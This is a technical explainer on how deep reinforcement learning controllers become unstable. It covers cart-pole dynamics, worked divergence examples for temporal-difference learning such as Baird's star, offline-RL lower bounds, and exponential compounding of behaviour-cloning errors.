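# Instability, divergence and compounding error in controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning

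## Feedback control, stability and how deep reinforcement learning trains a controller

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine, computes an action from the measurement, applies the action and measures again. Thermostats, autopilots and the balance systems of walking robots work this way. Engineers traditionally use equations of the machine's motion to derive the rule that turns measurements into actions. Reinforcement learning finds the rule by trial and error. A training program runs the machine, or more often a simulation of it, scores the outcome and adjusts the rule to raise the score. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

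This can go wrong during training, when the learned quantities grow without limit, or afterwards, when a network that scored well allows small errors to build up in the machine it controls.

### A pole on a cart

The usual teaching example is a pole balanced on a cart. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used simulation in which a free joint connects the pole to a cart on a frictionless track. The controller can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A run, or episode, starts with all four values within 0.05 of zero. It ends when the pole leans more than 12°, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

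Control theorists call the machine the plant and the system that chooses its actions the controller, while reinforcement learning researchers call them the environment and the agent (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, but here "controller" and "policy" mean the same thing. The plant and controller together form a closed loop, in which each state determines an action and each action helps determine the next state.

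*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper that includes a cart-pole benchmark, points out that a controller needs no information about the system's past if it has the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without the velocities, it does need that information, because a pole leaning 3° and falling looks the same as a pole leaning 3° and swinging back up.

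Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes out the physics. Let F be the push, M and m the masses of cart and pole, l half the pole's length, g gravity, θ the lean and ω its rate of change. Then

α = (F + m·l·ω²·sin θ) / (M + m)

angular acceleration = (g·sin θ − α·cos θ) / (l·(4/3 − m·cos²θ / (M + m)))

and the simulator moves each quantity forward by its rate of change times a short time step. The term g·sin θ is the source of the difficulty. With no push and a nearly upright, motionless pole, α is close to zero and the lean accelerates in proportion to itself. A push towards the side of the lean raises α and so works against the fall.

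A closed loop is stable if small disturbances stay small or die out. A good controller stabilizes the cart-pole, which is unstable without one.

### Reward, return and value

Training needs a score. The Farama version gives a reward of +1 for every step until the episode ends. The return is the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

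A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite and sets how far ahead the score reaches, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Murphy's example uses γ = 0.95 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so the score reaches about 2 seconds ahead.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. On the cart-pole with γ = 0.99, keeping the pole up forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no true value can exceed 100. If a network estimates a value of 5,000, its training has gone wrong.

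The same arithmetic shows that a reward can depend only loosely on stability. A controller that drops the pole after 200 steps still earns about 87 of the possible 100. A controller that lets the pole sway between −11° and +11° earns exactly as much as one that holds it still. Designers can change the reward so that it depends more on stability. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) trains small analogue networks on a cart-pole with a continuously variable force. It subtracts from each step's reward the cart's distance from the centre, the size of the lean, and smaller multiples of the two speeds. Even then, training maximises a sum of rewards, so it produces stability only to the extent that the sum depends on it.

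### How training changes the network

Value-based methods train a network to estimate Q and take the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known of them, each observed step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and training moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. The deep Q-network of 2015 stored past steps in a buffer and trained on random samples from it, so each step could be used many times. The data then come from older versions of the policy, which makes the learning off-policy. Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are called the "deadly triad" because together they can make training diverge. Q-learning works well for the two-push cart-pole,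 but when the force is continuous, finding the maximum is an optimisation problem in its own right.

Policy-gradient methods skip the value estimate and directly adjust a policy that gives a probability for each action. The oldest version, REINFORCE, runs an episode, computes the return G that followed each action, and changes the weights in the direction that makes the action more probable, by an amount proportional to G. On the cart-pole every return is positive, so every update favors the action taken, and good pushes become more probable relative to bad ones only because their updates are larger. Subtracting a baseline from G, such as the average return from that state, makes the update favor only actions that did better than usual and reduces the probability of those that did worse. Murphy notes that these methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy.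 However, the updates are noisy because a sensible push in an episode that later went badly counts as a bad push, and it takes many episodes for such accidents to average out.

Actor-critic methods train two functions side by side, a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). After each step the program computes

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

and raises the probability of the action if δ is positive, or lowers it if δ is negative. Suppose the critic's estimate was 80 before a push and is 75 after it. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, δ is −4.75 and the push becomes less likely. The same δ corrects the critic. This removes much of the noise and allows learning in the middle of an episode, but it brings bootstrapping back in. The analogue-network cart-pole used this scheme, over 1,000 episodes. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, two algorithms common in robotics research, are off-policy members of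 the family.

All of these methods are model-free, meaning they never build a predictor of the plant. Model-based learning first fits a function that predicts the next state and reward from the present state and action, then either uses it to search ahead or trains a policy on simulated runs. It is attractive because model-free methods may need very many interactions with the plant, which are slow and expensive on a physical machine. To simulate 50 steps, however, the program has to make 50 predictions in a row, each after the first starting from the state the model just predicted.

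### Three things called instability

Papers in this field use "instability" for at least three different events, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

Training diverges when the learned values or weights grow without limit, or far beyond what is possible, like the estimate of 5,000 above. The closed loop diverges when the plant's deviation from its intended state grows while the controller runs. A learned model's predictions diverge when their errors compound until the predicted run no longer resembles what the plant would do.

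Any of these can happen alone. If training inflates the Q estimates for "left" and "right" by one million each, both estimates are badly wrong, but the pole stays up because the choice depends only on which is larger. Closed-loop divergence can occur without any training, because an engineer can write a controller that pushes too weakly. It can also follow training that settled without trouble, if the real motor differs from the simulated one. The model's predictions may be useless at 200 steps even though a planner that plans only 10 steps ahead, and replans after every measurement, balances the pole.

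They can also cause one another. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Parmas and colleagues in which repeated nonlinear predictions made a learned model chaotic, and the chaos made gradients explode during training. Young and Pugeault themselves study small changes to the state under a finished policy, which they distinguish from earlier work on small changes to the policy's parameters during training.

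### How a small error grows

One number is enough to show the mechanism. Let x be the plant's deviation from its intended state. Suppose the closed loop multiplies x by a positive factor c at each step and the controller adds an error e of size at most ε:

x(t+1) = c·x(t) + e(t)

Errors of this kind have ordinary causes, such as imperfect actuators. In the cart-pole system in *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025), the policy requests a force of +10 or −10 newtons. A motor with its own low-level controller produces the actual force, which varies continuously and may differ from the request.

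Start at x(0) = 0 and follow the errors:

x(1) = e(0)

x(2) = c·e(0) + e(1)

x(3) = c²·e(0) + c·e(1) + e(2)

Each error gets another factor of c for every step that passes after it. After T steps the deviation is therefore at most ε·(1 + c + c² + … + c^(T−1)), which sums to

ε·(c^T − 1) / (c − 1)

for any c other than 1, and to ε·T when c is exactly 1.

With c = 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 10ε, however long the loop runs. With c = 1.1, the total can reach about 1,164ε after 50 steps, of which the first error accounts for 107ε. These totals assume the worst case, in which every error has the maximum size ε and the same direction. Independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation ε partly cancel, so the typical deviation after 50 steps is about 256ε with c = 1.1 and 2.3ε with c = 0.9.

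Making the controller more accurate helps little when c is above 1. The bound on the deviation is proportional to ε, so halving ε halves the bound at any given step. But at c = 1.1 the bound doubles about every seven steps, so halving ε delays it from reaching a given size by only about seven steps.

In a learned controller, c depends partly on training. Suppose a plant on its own multiplies its deviation x by 1.1 at each step, and the controller's action is −k·x, where k is the gain, or strength of the correction. The closed loop then has c = 1.1 − k. A gain of 0.2 gives c = 0.9, so the deviation shrinks, but a gain of 0.05 gives c = 1.05, and the loop diverges even though the controller always pushes in the right direction. The loop also diverges if the gain is above 2.1, because c is then less than −1 and the deviation flips sign at each step while growing. In that case, the bound uses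 the absolute value |c| instead of c.

| Gain k | Factor c | Largest deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.5ε | 9.9ε | 10ε |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10ε | 50ε | 100ε |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 12.6ε | 209ε | 2,610ε |
| 0 | 1.1 | 15.9ε | 1,164ε | 137,796ε |

In the 10-step column, the worst loop is less than two and a half times as far from the target as the best, so a short test could easily miss the difference. Comparing actions near the target would miss it too. At x = 0.01, the gains 0.2 and 0.05 produce actions that differ by only 0.0015, yet one loop settles and the other diverges. For a neural network, the slope of its output near the target state corresponds to k. A training procedure that scores only rewards, or only the match to recorded actions (behaviour cloning), never checks this slope directly.

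### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two copies of the scalar loop have identical errors but slightly different starting points. The errors cancel in the difference, so the gap between the copies is multiplied by |c| at each step and is |c|^t times its original size after t steps. The logarithm of that ratio, divided by t, is ln|c|. This is the loop's Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. It is about 0.095 for c = 1.1, 0.049 for c = 1.05 and −0.105 for c = 0.9.

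A real plant has several state variables and a growth factor that changes from place to place, so the general definition takes an average along the trajectory. Young and Pugeault state it for a state s and a slightly displaced copy ŝ:

λ₁ = lim(t→∞) lim(ŝ₀→s₀) (1/t)·ln( |sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

The inner limit takes the starting gap to zero before the outer limit takes time to infinity. If the order were reversed, the definition would fail for any machine with a limited range of motion, because the gap could not grow beyond that range.

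A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction of displacement, and λ₁ is the largest. Their sum is the growth rate of a small volume of starting states. If λ₁ is negative, neighbouring trajectories converge and the system is stable in this sense. If λ₁ and the sum are both positive, Young and Pugeault class the system as unstable. If λ₁ is positive but the sum is negative, the system is chaotic. Trajectories then separate exponentially but remain inside a bounded region, so the machine may keep doing roughly the right thing while its exact path becomes unpredictable.

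The Lyapunov exponent measures whether nearby trajectories converge or diverge, regardless of whether they reach the target. A pole that has fallen and come to rest with friction in its joint can therefore have a negative exponent. A high reward does not determine the exponent's sign either. Young and Pugeault found that SAC and TD3 produced negative largest exponents on simulated cart-pole tasks. On walking and running tasks, every algorithm they trained, including SAC and TD3, earned good rewards but produced a chaotic closed loop.

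## Proofs that learning a value function can diverge

Training can diverge on a problem with two states, no randomness and no rewards, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018). The first state always leads to the second. The value function has a single weight, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Since every reward is zero, both true values are zero, and w = 0 gives them exactly.

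Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the rule that corrects the critic in actor-critic methods, changes w by the step size α, times the error δ, times the slope of the estimate with respect to w. At the first state the slope is 1 and the error is

δ = 0 + γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)·w

so one update gives

w ← w + α·(2γ − 1)·w = (1 + α·(2γ − 1))·w

If γ exceeds 1/2, the multiplier exceeds 1 and w moves away from zero, whatever its sign. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.098, and w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. A smaller step only delays this growth, which takes about 960 updates with α = 0.01. The estimate w never reaches its target of 1.98w, because raising w by one unit raises the target by 1.98 units.

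Now suppose the program also updates the second state, which ends the episode with a reward of zero. The target there is 0, the estimate is 2w and the slope is 2:

w ← w + α·(0 − 2w)·2 = (1 − 4α)·w

With α = 0.1, this multiplies w by 0.6. One update at each state multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, and ten such pairs bring w below 2% of its starting value. Only the data differ from the earlier case. A controller that runs each episode to its end visits both states equally often, so on-policy data make w converge. For small steps, w shrinks on average if more than about one update in five is at the second state.

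The required share depends on the plant. In the version that van Hasselt and colleagues use, the second state leads back to itself instead of ending the episode, so its target is 2γw, almost equal to its estimate. At γ = 0.99, an update there lowers w by only 0.04αw, while an update at the first state raises w by 0.98αw. With equal numbers of updates at the two states, w still diverges for any γ above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, the second state needs about 25 updates for each one at the first. On-policy data include enough of them because the system stays in the second state long after it has left the first. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) instead puts 99% of the data at the first state and finds that w grows at a rate of about 0.97 per unit of step size.

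### Baird's star

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) had already presented a larger example with the same fault. The textbook version that Murphy reproduces has seven states and two actions. The "solid" action always leads to the bottom state, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the six upper states at random. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.99. The program has to evaluate a policy that always takes the solid action, but it learns from data generated by a policy that takes that action only one time in seven, so all seven states appear equally often.

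The estimate has eight weights. It is 2wᵢ + w₈ for upper state i and w₇ + 2w₈ for the bottom state. Setting every weight to zero again gives the exact answer. Only the solid transitions provide information about the policy being evaluated, and they all lead to the bottom state.

Suppose the target exceeds each upper estimate by δ. An update at upper state i raises wᵢ by 2αδ and w₈ by αδ. After one update at each of the six upper states, each upper estimate has risen by 10αδ. The bottom estimate has risen by 12αδ because it includes w₈ twice, so the gap has widened. The bottom state's own update lowers its estimate, but too weakly to stop the weights from growing without limit, because the state leads back to itself and its target is 99% of its current estimate.

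### On-policy convergence and its limits

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD learning converges under certain conditions. They consider a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A plant under a fixed controller is a Markov chain if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The weights converge with probability 1 to a unique limit if the program updates states in the order the chain visits them, the features are linearly independent, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

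Their proof measures the error of a value function by squaring the error at each state and weighting it by how often the chain visits that state in the long run. In this measure, averaging over next states cannot enlarge an error, and multiplying by the discount factor γ then shrinks it. Fitting a linear function to the resulting targets cannot enlarge it either. Each round of computing targets and fitting to them therefore brings the estimate closer to the limit.

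With other weightings, the fitting step can increase the error by more than the discount reduces it. In the two-state example, fitting only the first state's target multiplies w by 1.98, while fitting both states with equal weight, with the second ending the episode, multiplies it by about 0.4.

The value function that learning converges to may still be inaccurate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that its error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any linear function of the same features could achieve, a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound is tighter when the algorithm uses longer stretches of observed reward before bootstrapping. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls the length of these stretches, and the factor becomes (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), or about 11 for λ = 0.9 at the same γ.

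They also proved a converse. For any discount factor between 0 and 1, and any fixed sampling distribution over at least two states, there is a chain with zero costs and a one-weight linear estimate for which TD learning diverges. A designer who fixes the sampling distribution in advance, without regard to how the chain moves, therefore cannot rule out divergence.

TD learning can also diverge with on-policy data if the value estimate is nonlinear. Their last example has three states, zero costs and an estimate with one parameter. As the parameter grows, the three estimated values trace an outward spiral. Each TD target is a rotated and slightly shrunken copy of the current estimate, and the nearest point to it on the spiral lies further out, so the parameter and the estimates grow without limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether such divergence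 could happen with neural networks.

Their convergence theorem also assumes that the policy is fixed, but training a controller keeps changing the policy. Gordon fills part of this gap in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proving that the weights of SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning, cannot diverge, although they may oscillate forever within a bounded region. The same holds for V(0), the algorithm used in the backgammon program TD-Gammon.

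### What each part of the deadly triad contributes

Function approximation lets an update at one state change the estimates at others, which does not happen in a table with a separate entry for every state. Q-learning with a table converges even off-policy if the program keeps visiting every state-action pair and reduces its step size appropriately. But tables grow quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each of the cart-pole's four variables into 100 intervals gives 100 million states, and every further variable multiplies that by 100. Updates to a table also do not generalize to neighbouring states.

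Bootstrapping makes the target depend on the weights. If the program instead waited for the episode to end and used the actual return, the first state's target in the two-state example would be 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9. However, actual returns are noisy, and the program must wait for them. A compromise is to add up n observed rewards before bootstrapping, which multiplies the later estimate by γⁿ instead of γ. This weakens the feedback but adds noise.

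Off-policy data can produce too few updates at the states whose estimates serve as targets. Learning on-policy corrects this, but the program must then gather new data whenever the policy changes, and it cannot use an older controller's logs. TD-Gammon could gather new data because it generated its own games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts its success with Baird's example, noting that both combined bootstrapping with function approximation but only TD-Gammon learned from the policy it was evaluating.

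The survey adds that any two of the three parts are safe together. The 1997 theorem supports this for linear estimates of a fixed policy's value. It is not true in general, because in the spiral example bootstrapping with a nonlinear estimate diverges even on on-policy data.

### Algorithms that keep all three

Researchers have also tried to keep all three parts and change the update. According to Murphy, the divergence occurs because TD learning's targets change with its weights, so its updates do not descend any fixed error function. Baird proposed residual-gradient algorithms, which descend the squared difference between each estimate and its bootstrapped target. Their updates also account for how the target depends on the weights. They are guaranteed to converge, but they can be very slow and may settle on a different solution from TD learning.

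*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two most important remedies for divergence when evaluating a fixed policy. Gradient TD descends a different objective, and emphatic TD reweights the updates. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, notes that the gradient methods prevent divergence on Baird's star but converge very slowly there.

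Recent theorems extend the list of safe cases:

- *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that ordinary off-policy linear TD converges if the chains under both policies are reversible and have the same structure, and the discount factor meets a further condition. In a reversible chain, each transition happens as often as its reverse in the long run. Machines with momentum usually violate this. A cart moving right goes from position 0 to position 0.02, but it never makes the opposite step while still moving right.
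- *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers TDC, a gradient method nearly as fast as ordinary TD, combined with eligibility traces, which spread each correction over recently visited states. Earlier proofs for this combination needed an extra step that forced the weights back into a bounded set, and the new one does not.
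- *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable form of linear Q-learning with a target network, a delayed copy of the estimate that supplies the targets, and truncation, which limits the size of the values. To reach an error ε it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, plus an unavoidable error from the linear approximation. Without these changes, linear Q-learning can be unstable, and its general behaviour is still an open problem.

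All three results concern linear estimates. Murphy also describes a 2024 proof that nonlinear TD learning converges, even off-policy. The proof requires a sufficiently wide network whose final layer has normalised inputs and bounded weights. These conditions already prevent the network from producing arbitrarily large values.

### When a deep Q-learning update contracts

In deep Q-learning, the estimate is nonlinear and the target policy changes with it, so the 1997 theorem does not apply. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) examine whether a single update is a contraction, a map that multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeatedly applying a contraction converges to the same fixed point from any start. They measure the distance between two value functions as the largest difference between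 them at any state-action pair.

If Q is the list of estimates for all pairs, a small update changes it approximately to

Q + α·K·D·(T\*Q − Q)

T\*Q is the list of bootstrapped targets. D is a diagonal matrix containing each pair's share ρ of the data. K describes generalisation. Its entry K_ij, the inner product of the gradients of estimates i and j with respect to the network's weights, measures how far an update at pair j moves the estimate at pair i. Because the three are multiplied together, the effect of each depends on the others.

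When the value function is stored as a table, K is the identity matrix, so updating one pair's estimate does not change the others. The update is then a contraction if the step is small enough and every pair appears in the data. A pair missing from the data keeps its initial estimate, and any error in that estimate enters the estimates of other pairs through bootstrapping.

With generalisation, Achiam and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction if two conditions hold for every pair i:

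α·K_ii·ρ_i < 1

(1 + γ)·Σ |K_ij|·ρ_j ≤ (1 − γ)·K_ii·ρ_i

where the sum runs over all other pairs j. The first condition prevents an update from overshooting its own target. The second limits spillover from other pairs, and at γ = 0.99 their combined effect on an estimate may be at most 1/199 of the effect of the pair's own updates.

Achiam and colleagues call the second condition "extremely restrictive", and a smooth network can hardly meet it on a continuous plant. If two cart-pole states differ by only 0.01° in pole angle, the network's gradients at those states are almost identical, so training on one state changes both value estimates by almost the same amount. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still train successfully. For instance, the two-state example converges when both states receive updates and the second ends the episode, even though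 K₁₂ is 2 and K₁₁ is 1.

The formula assumes small steps, and in a neural network K and the data change as training proceeds. Achiam and colleagues prove that a sequence of different contractions still converges if they share a fixed point. They doubt that updates in practical networks are contractions, and use the analysis mainly to explain how faults reinforce one another. For example, generalisation may slightly raise the estimates for actions missing from the data. Bootstrapping carries the increase to the preceding states, and training on those states raises the estimates for the missing actions again. A network that generalised less would leave these estimates near their initial values, where they would be wrong but would not necessarily grow.

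### A lower bound for learning from fixed data

Changing the algorithm can prevent divergence but can't make up for information missing from the data. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves a lower bound that applies to every algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The plants in the proof run for H steps with rewards between −1 and 1, and the algorithm must estimate the value of a given policy.

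The proof assumes that the true value function of every policy is exactly linear in d known features, so the approximation itself causes no error. It also assumes that the data cover all d directions of the feature space equally, which is the best coverage possible for features of bounded length. When the horizon H is one step, the problem is ordinary regression, and a modest number of samples suffices. For longer horizons, every algorithm still has some plant on which it needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about 10 billion samples.

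The number comes from how the example is constructed. Let m be d/2. Each time step has m ordinary states and one special state, and the data contain only the ordinary ones. From any state, the first action leads to the special state of the next time step, and the second leads to the same state's counterpart in the next time step. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by √m. Since the value is linear in the features, the special state's value is √m times the value of taking the first action in an ordinary state.

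The ordinary states give no reward until the last step, when each gives +1 or −1 with an average of r₀. This average is 0 in one version of the plant and m^(−H/2) in the other. The value grows by a factor of √m with each step back from the end, so the first special state has value 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. An algorithm can tell the versions apart only from the final rewards, whose averages differ by 0.00001 when m = 10 and H = 10. Detecting a bias of size b in these rewards takes about 1/b² samples, which is m^H here.

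Wang and colleagues call this geometric error amplification. The error grows as it does in the scalar loop, with √m in place of c, but it travels backwards through the value estimates instead of forwards through the plant. Least-squares policy evaluation, which fits a linear function at the last step and works backwards from there, is correct on average in this setting, but its variance grows exponentially with H.

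The bound does not apply in several cases. If a program can run the policy and record the returns, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem. A polynomial number is also enough with fixed data if the data cover the features well and policy completeness holds. Policy completeness is a stronger assumption, under which the bootstrapped target of any linear estimate is itself linear. Learning from fixed data also works if their distribution is close to that of the policy being evaluated. Wang and colleagues measure the mismatch at each step by a number C_h of at least 1, and their bound on the squared error contains the product of these numbers. Even a mild mismatch of 1.1 at every step multiplies this error bound by about 13,800 over 100 steps.

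*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) extends the result to plants that run forever. Its hard cases arise when d·γ² exceeds 1, where d is the number of features. At γ = 0.99, this includes any problem with two or more features. With the best possible coverage, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. If coverage in the weakest direction falls to γ² times the best possible, a loss of 2% at γ = 0.99, some problems cannot be solved with any amount of data. Low distribution shift again makes learning feasible.

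### From worst cases to ordinary training

These results prove that learning can diverge, but a small change to an example can reverse the outcome. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number, u, to the two-state example, making the estimates w·(1 + u) and w·(2 + u). From the same starting point, with equal updates at both states, the estimates first grew as if diverging, then fell back to the correct value of zero. Neural networks have far more learnable numbers, so we cannot tell from the two-state example alone whether a network will diverge.

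The lower bound is also a worst case. Wang and colleagues construct a problem in which the value of a state missing from the data depends on a reward difference so small that it is hard to detect. A real plant may have no such state, or its logs may include it.

Achiam and colleagues know of no guarantee that deep Q-learning in its standard form converges, yet the deep Q-network combined all three parts of the triad and learned to play many Atari games. Proofs that divergence is possible don't establish how likely it is, so van Hasselt and colleagues counted how often it happened in training runs.

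## Proofs that imitation errors compound in a closed loop

Many controllers learn from demonstrations before reinforcement learning, since a robot that can already roughly copy a person usually needs less trial and error than one that starts from random motions. Compounding error is easier to analyse in the copying stage because it involves no rewards, value estimates or bootstrapping. Any failure must therefore come from the network's action errors and the plant's response to them.

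Behaviour cloning fits a network to pairs of states and expert actions by regression. The guarantees of regression cover only states from the same distribution as the training data, but the states a controller meets depend on its own earlier actions. Suppose an expert keeps the cart-pole within 1° of vertical, and the clone has a tiny error on the recorded states but pushes slightly too weakly. The pole drifts to 2°, where there are no recordings, so the clone has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates badly, the pole reaches 4°, even further from the recorded states.

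### Counting mistakes

Ross and Bagnell put a number on this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1, and suppose that on the expert's states the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost from then on. Adding this up over all t gives an extra cost of at most

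ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T·(T + 1)/2

which is of order εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10, out of a maximum cost of 100 (the sum itself is 5.05). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an inequality that leads to the same order. It multiplies the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states, εT, by the largest cost that can follow a mistake, which is at most T.

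Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in 2011 to close the gap between the recorded states and the states the controller meets. DAgger trains a first policy on the demonstrations and runs it. The expert then labels the visited states with the correct actions, which are added to the data for the next round of training. After several rounds, ε is the mistake rate on the states the learner itself visits. The learner makes about εT mistakes per run, so if each costs at most u, the extra cost is at most about u·εT plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. In the example, with u = 1, u·εT is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning.

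The bound rises back to 10 if one wrong push can drop the pole for the rest of the run, because u is then as large as T. DAgger's ε may also be larger than the clone's, because the learner has to match the expert in all the unusual states its early versions reach. DAgger also requires running those early versions on the plant and having the expert choose actions in situations it would never have entered.

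### When cloning beats the quadratic bound

A cloned policy can avoid the factor T² without an expert available during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies training with the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a run is the negative log-probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits the policy to entire runs instead of separate steps.

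If the clone's run differs from the expert's with probability p, the extra cost is at most p times the largest possible total cost. This bound does not depend on the horizon T if neither p nor the largest total cost grows with T. When every step can cost up to 1, the bound is p·T. If p = 0.001 over a whole 100-step run, that gives 0.1, the same as for DAgger in the example above.

This works for chess moves or words, where a network can often choose exactly the expert's action. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that it fails for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. They consider a learner that estimates a function of one variable with bounded slope from n exact samples. Its error can be as small as 1/n, yet it matches the function exactly with probability zero. A motor command of 3.001 newtons counts as a mistake if the expert used 3, so ε is 1 at every step. A bound of order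 T² is then uninformative, because the total cost cannot exceed T.

Designers can round actions to a grid, which makes exact matches possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the error is then, in general, at least of the order of the number of steps times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. With 100 steps and a rounding error of 0.001, an error of order 0.1 remains however many demonstrations the expert gives. The error can be much larger than this lower limit because, according to Simchowitz and colleagues, rounding errors can compound exponentially instead of just adding up.

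### Exponential error on a stable plant

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation errors can grow exponentially even on a plant that returns to rest when left alone. Such growth is expected on a plant that is unstable without control.

They use a demanding definition of stability. Take two copies of the plant with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any starting states and any actions,

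|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C·ρ^t·|x(1) − x′(1)| + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·|u(k) − u′(k)|

where the sum runs over steps k = 1 to t. The effect of a different start, or of a different action at one moment, thus dies out exponentially. The plant satisfies this both on its own (open-loop stability) and under the expert's control (closed-loop stability). The expert is deterministic, and both the plant and the expert respond smoothly to changes. The learner has n demonstrations of T steps each, does not know the plant's equations, and cannot experiment.

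The theorem concerns what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies. A simple policy chooses its action from the current state alone, its average action has a slope of at most L and a curvature of at most M, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. The definition covers an ordinary smooth network, with or without fixed Gaussian noise.

For a suitable family of plants and experts, some simple policy achieves a total action error of order ε = n^(−s/k) on the expert's own runs. Here k is the number of inputs of an unknown function that the learner has to estimate, and s describes how smooth that function is. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a plant in the family on which the extra cost in use is at least a constant times

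min( 1.05^T·ε, 1/(M·L²) )

The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. More demonstrations reduce ε but do not change this factor. When s = k, ε is proportional to 1/n, so doubling the number of demonstrations makes the error reach a given size about 14 steps later.

The theorem restricts only the trained policy, so it covers behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a reward from the demonstrations) without further trials, and offline reinforcement learning on the same data. It holds even if the learner knows the cost function. A companion theorem shows that the large error occurs with at least a fixed probability, so it is not explained by rare disasters.

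### Two plants that look the same

The proof rests on two plants, each with two state variables. With one convenient choice of its parameter, they are

Plant A: x₁ ← 1.25·x₁ + 0.375·x₂ + u₁, x₂ ← −0.375·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + u₂

Plant B: x₁ ← −0.9375·x₁ + 0.375·x₂ + u₁, x₂ ← 0.5·x₂ + u₂

Both plants are stable without control. In plant A, a deviation in x₁ grows at first, but it also drives x₂ in the opposite direction, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back.

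Each plant has its own expert. Both experts cancel the influence of x₂ on x₁ by choosing u₁ = −0.375·x₂ whenever x₁ is zero. The demonstrations near the target all start with x₁ = 0 and stay there, so they look identical on the two plants. A learner that copies them removes the pull that kept plant A stable. After that, x₁ evolves on its own:

Plant A: x₁ ← (1.25 + a)·x₁

Plant B: x₁ ← (−0.9375 + a)·x₁

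where a is the learner's own response to x₁, which no demonstration reveals. Plant A is stable only if a lies between −2.25 and −0.25, and plant B only if it lies between −0.0625 and 1.9375. No value of a satisfies both. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.156, multiplies the deviation by about 1.094 per step on either plant, or 88-fold in 50 steps.

To create the deviation in x₁, the proof starts half of the demonstrations in a separate region, where the expert must cancel an unknown curved function and lands exactly on the target. The learner has only an estimate of the function, so it lands slightly off, at a small non-zero x₁ that the expert never visits near the target.

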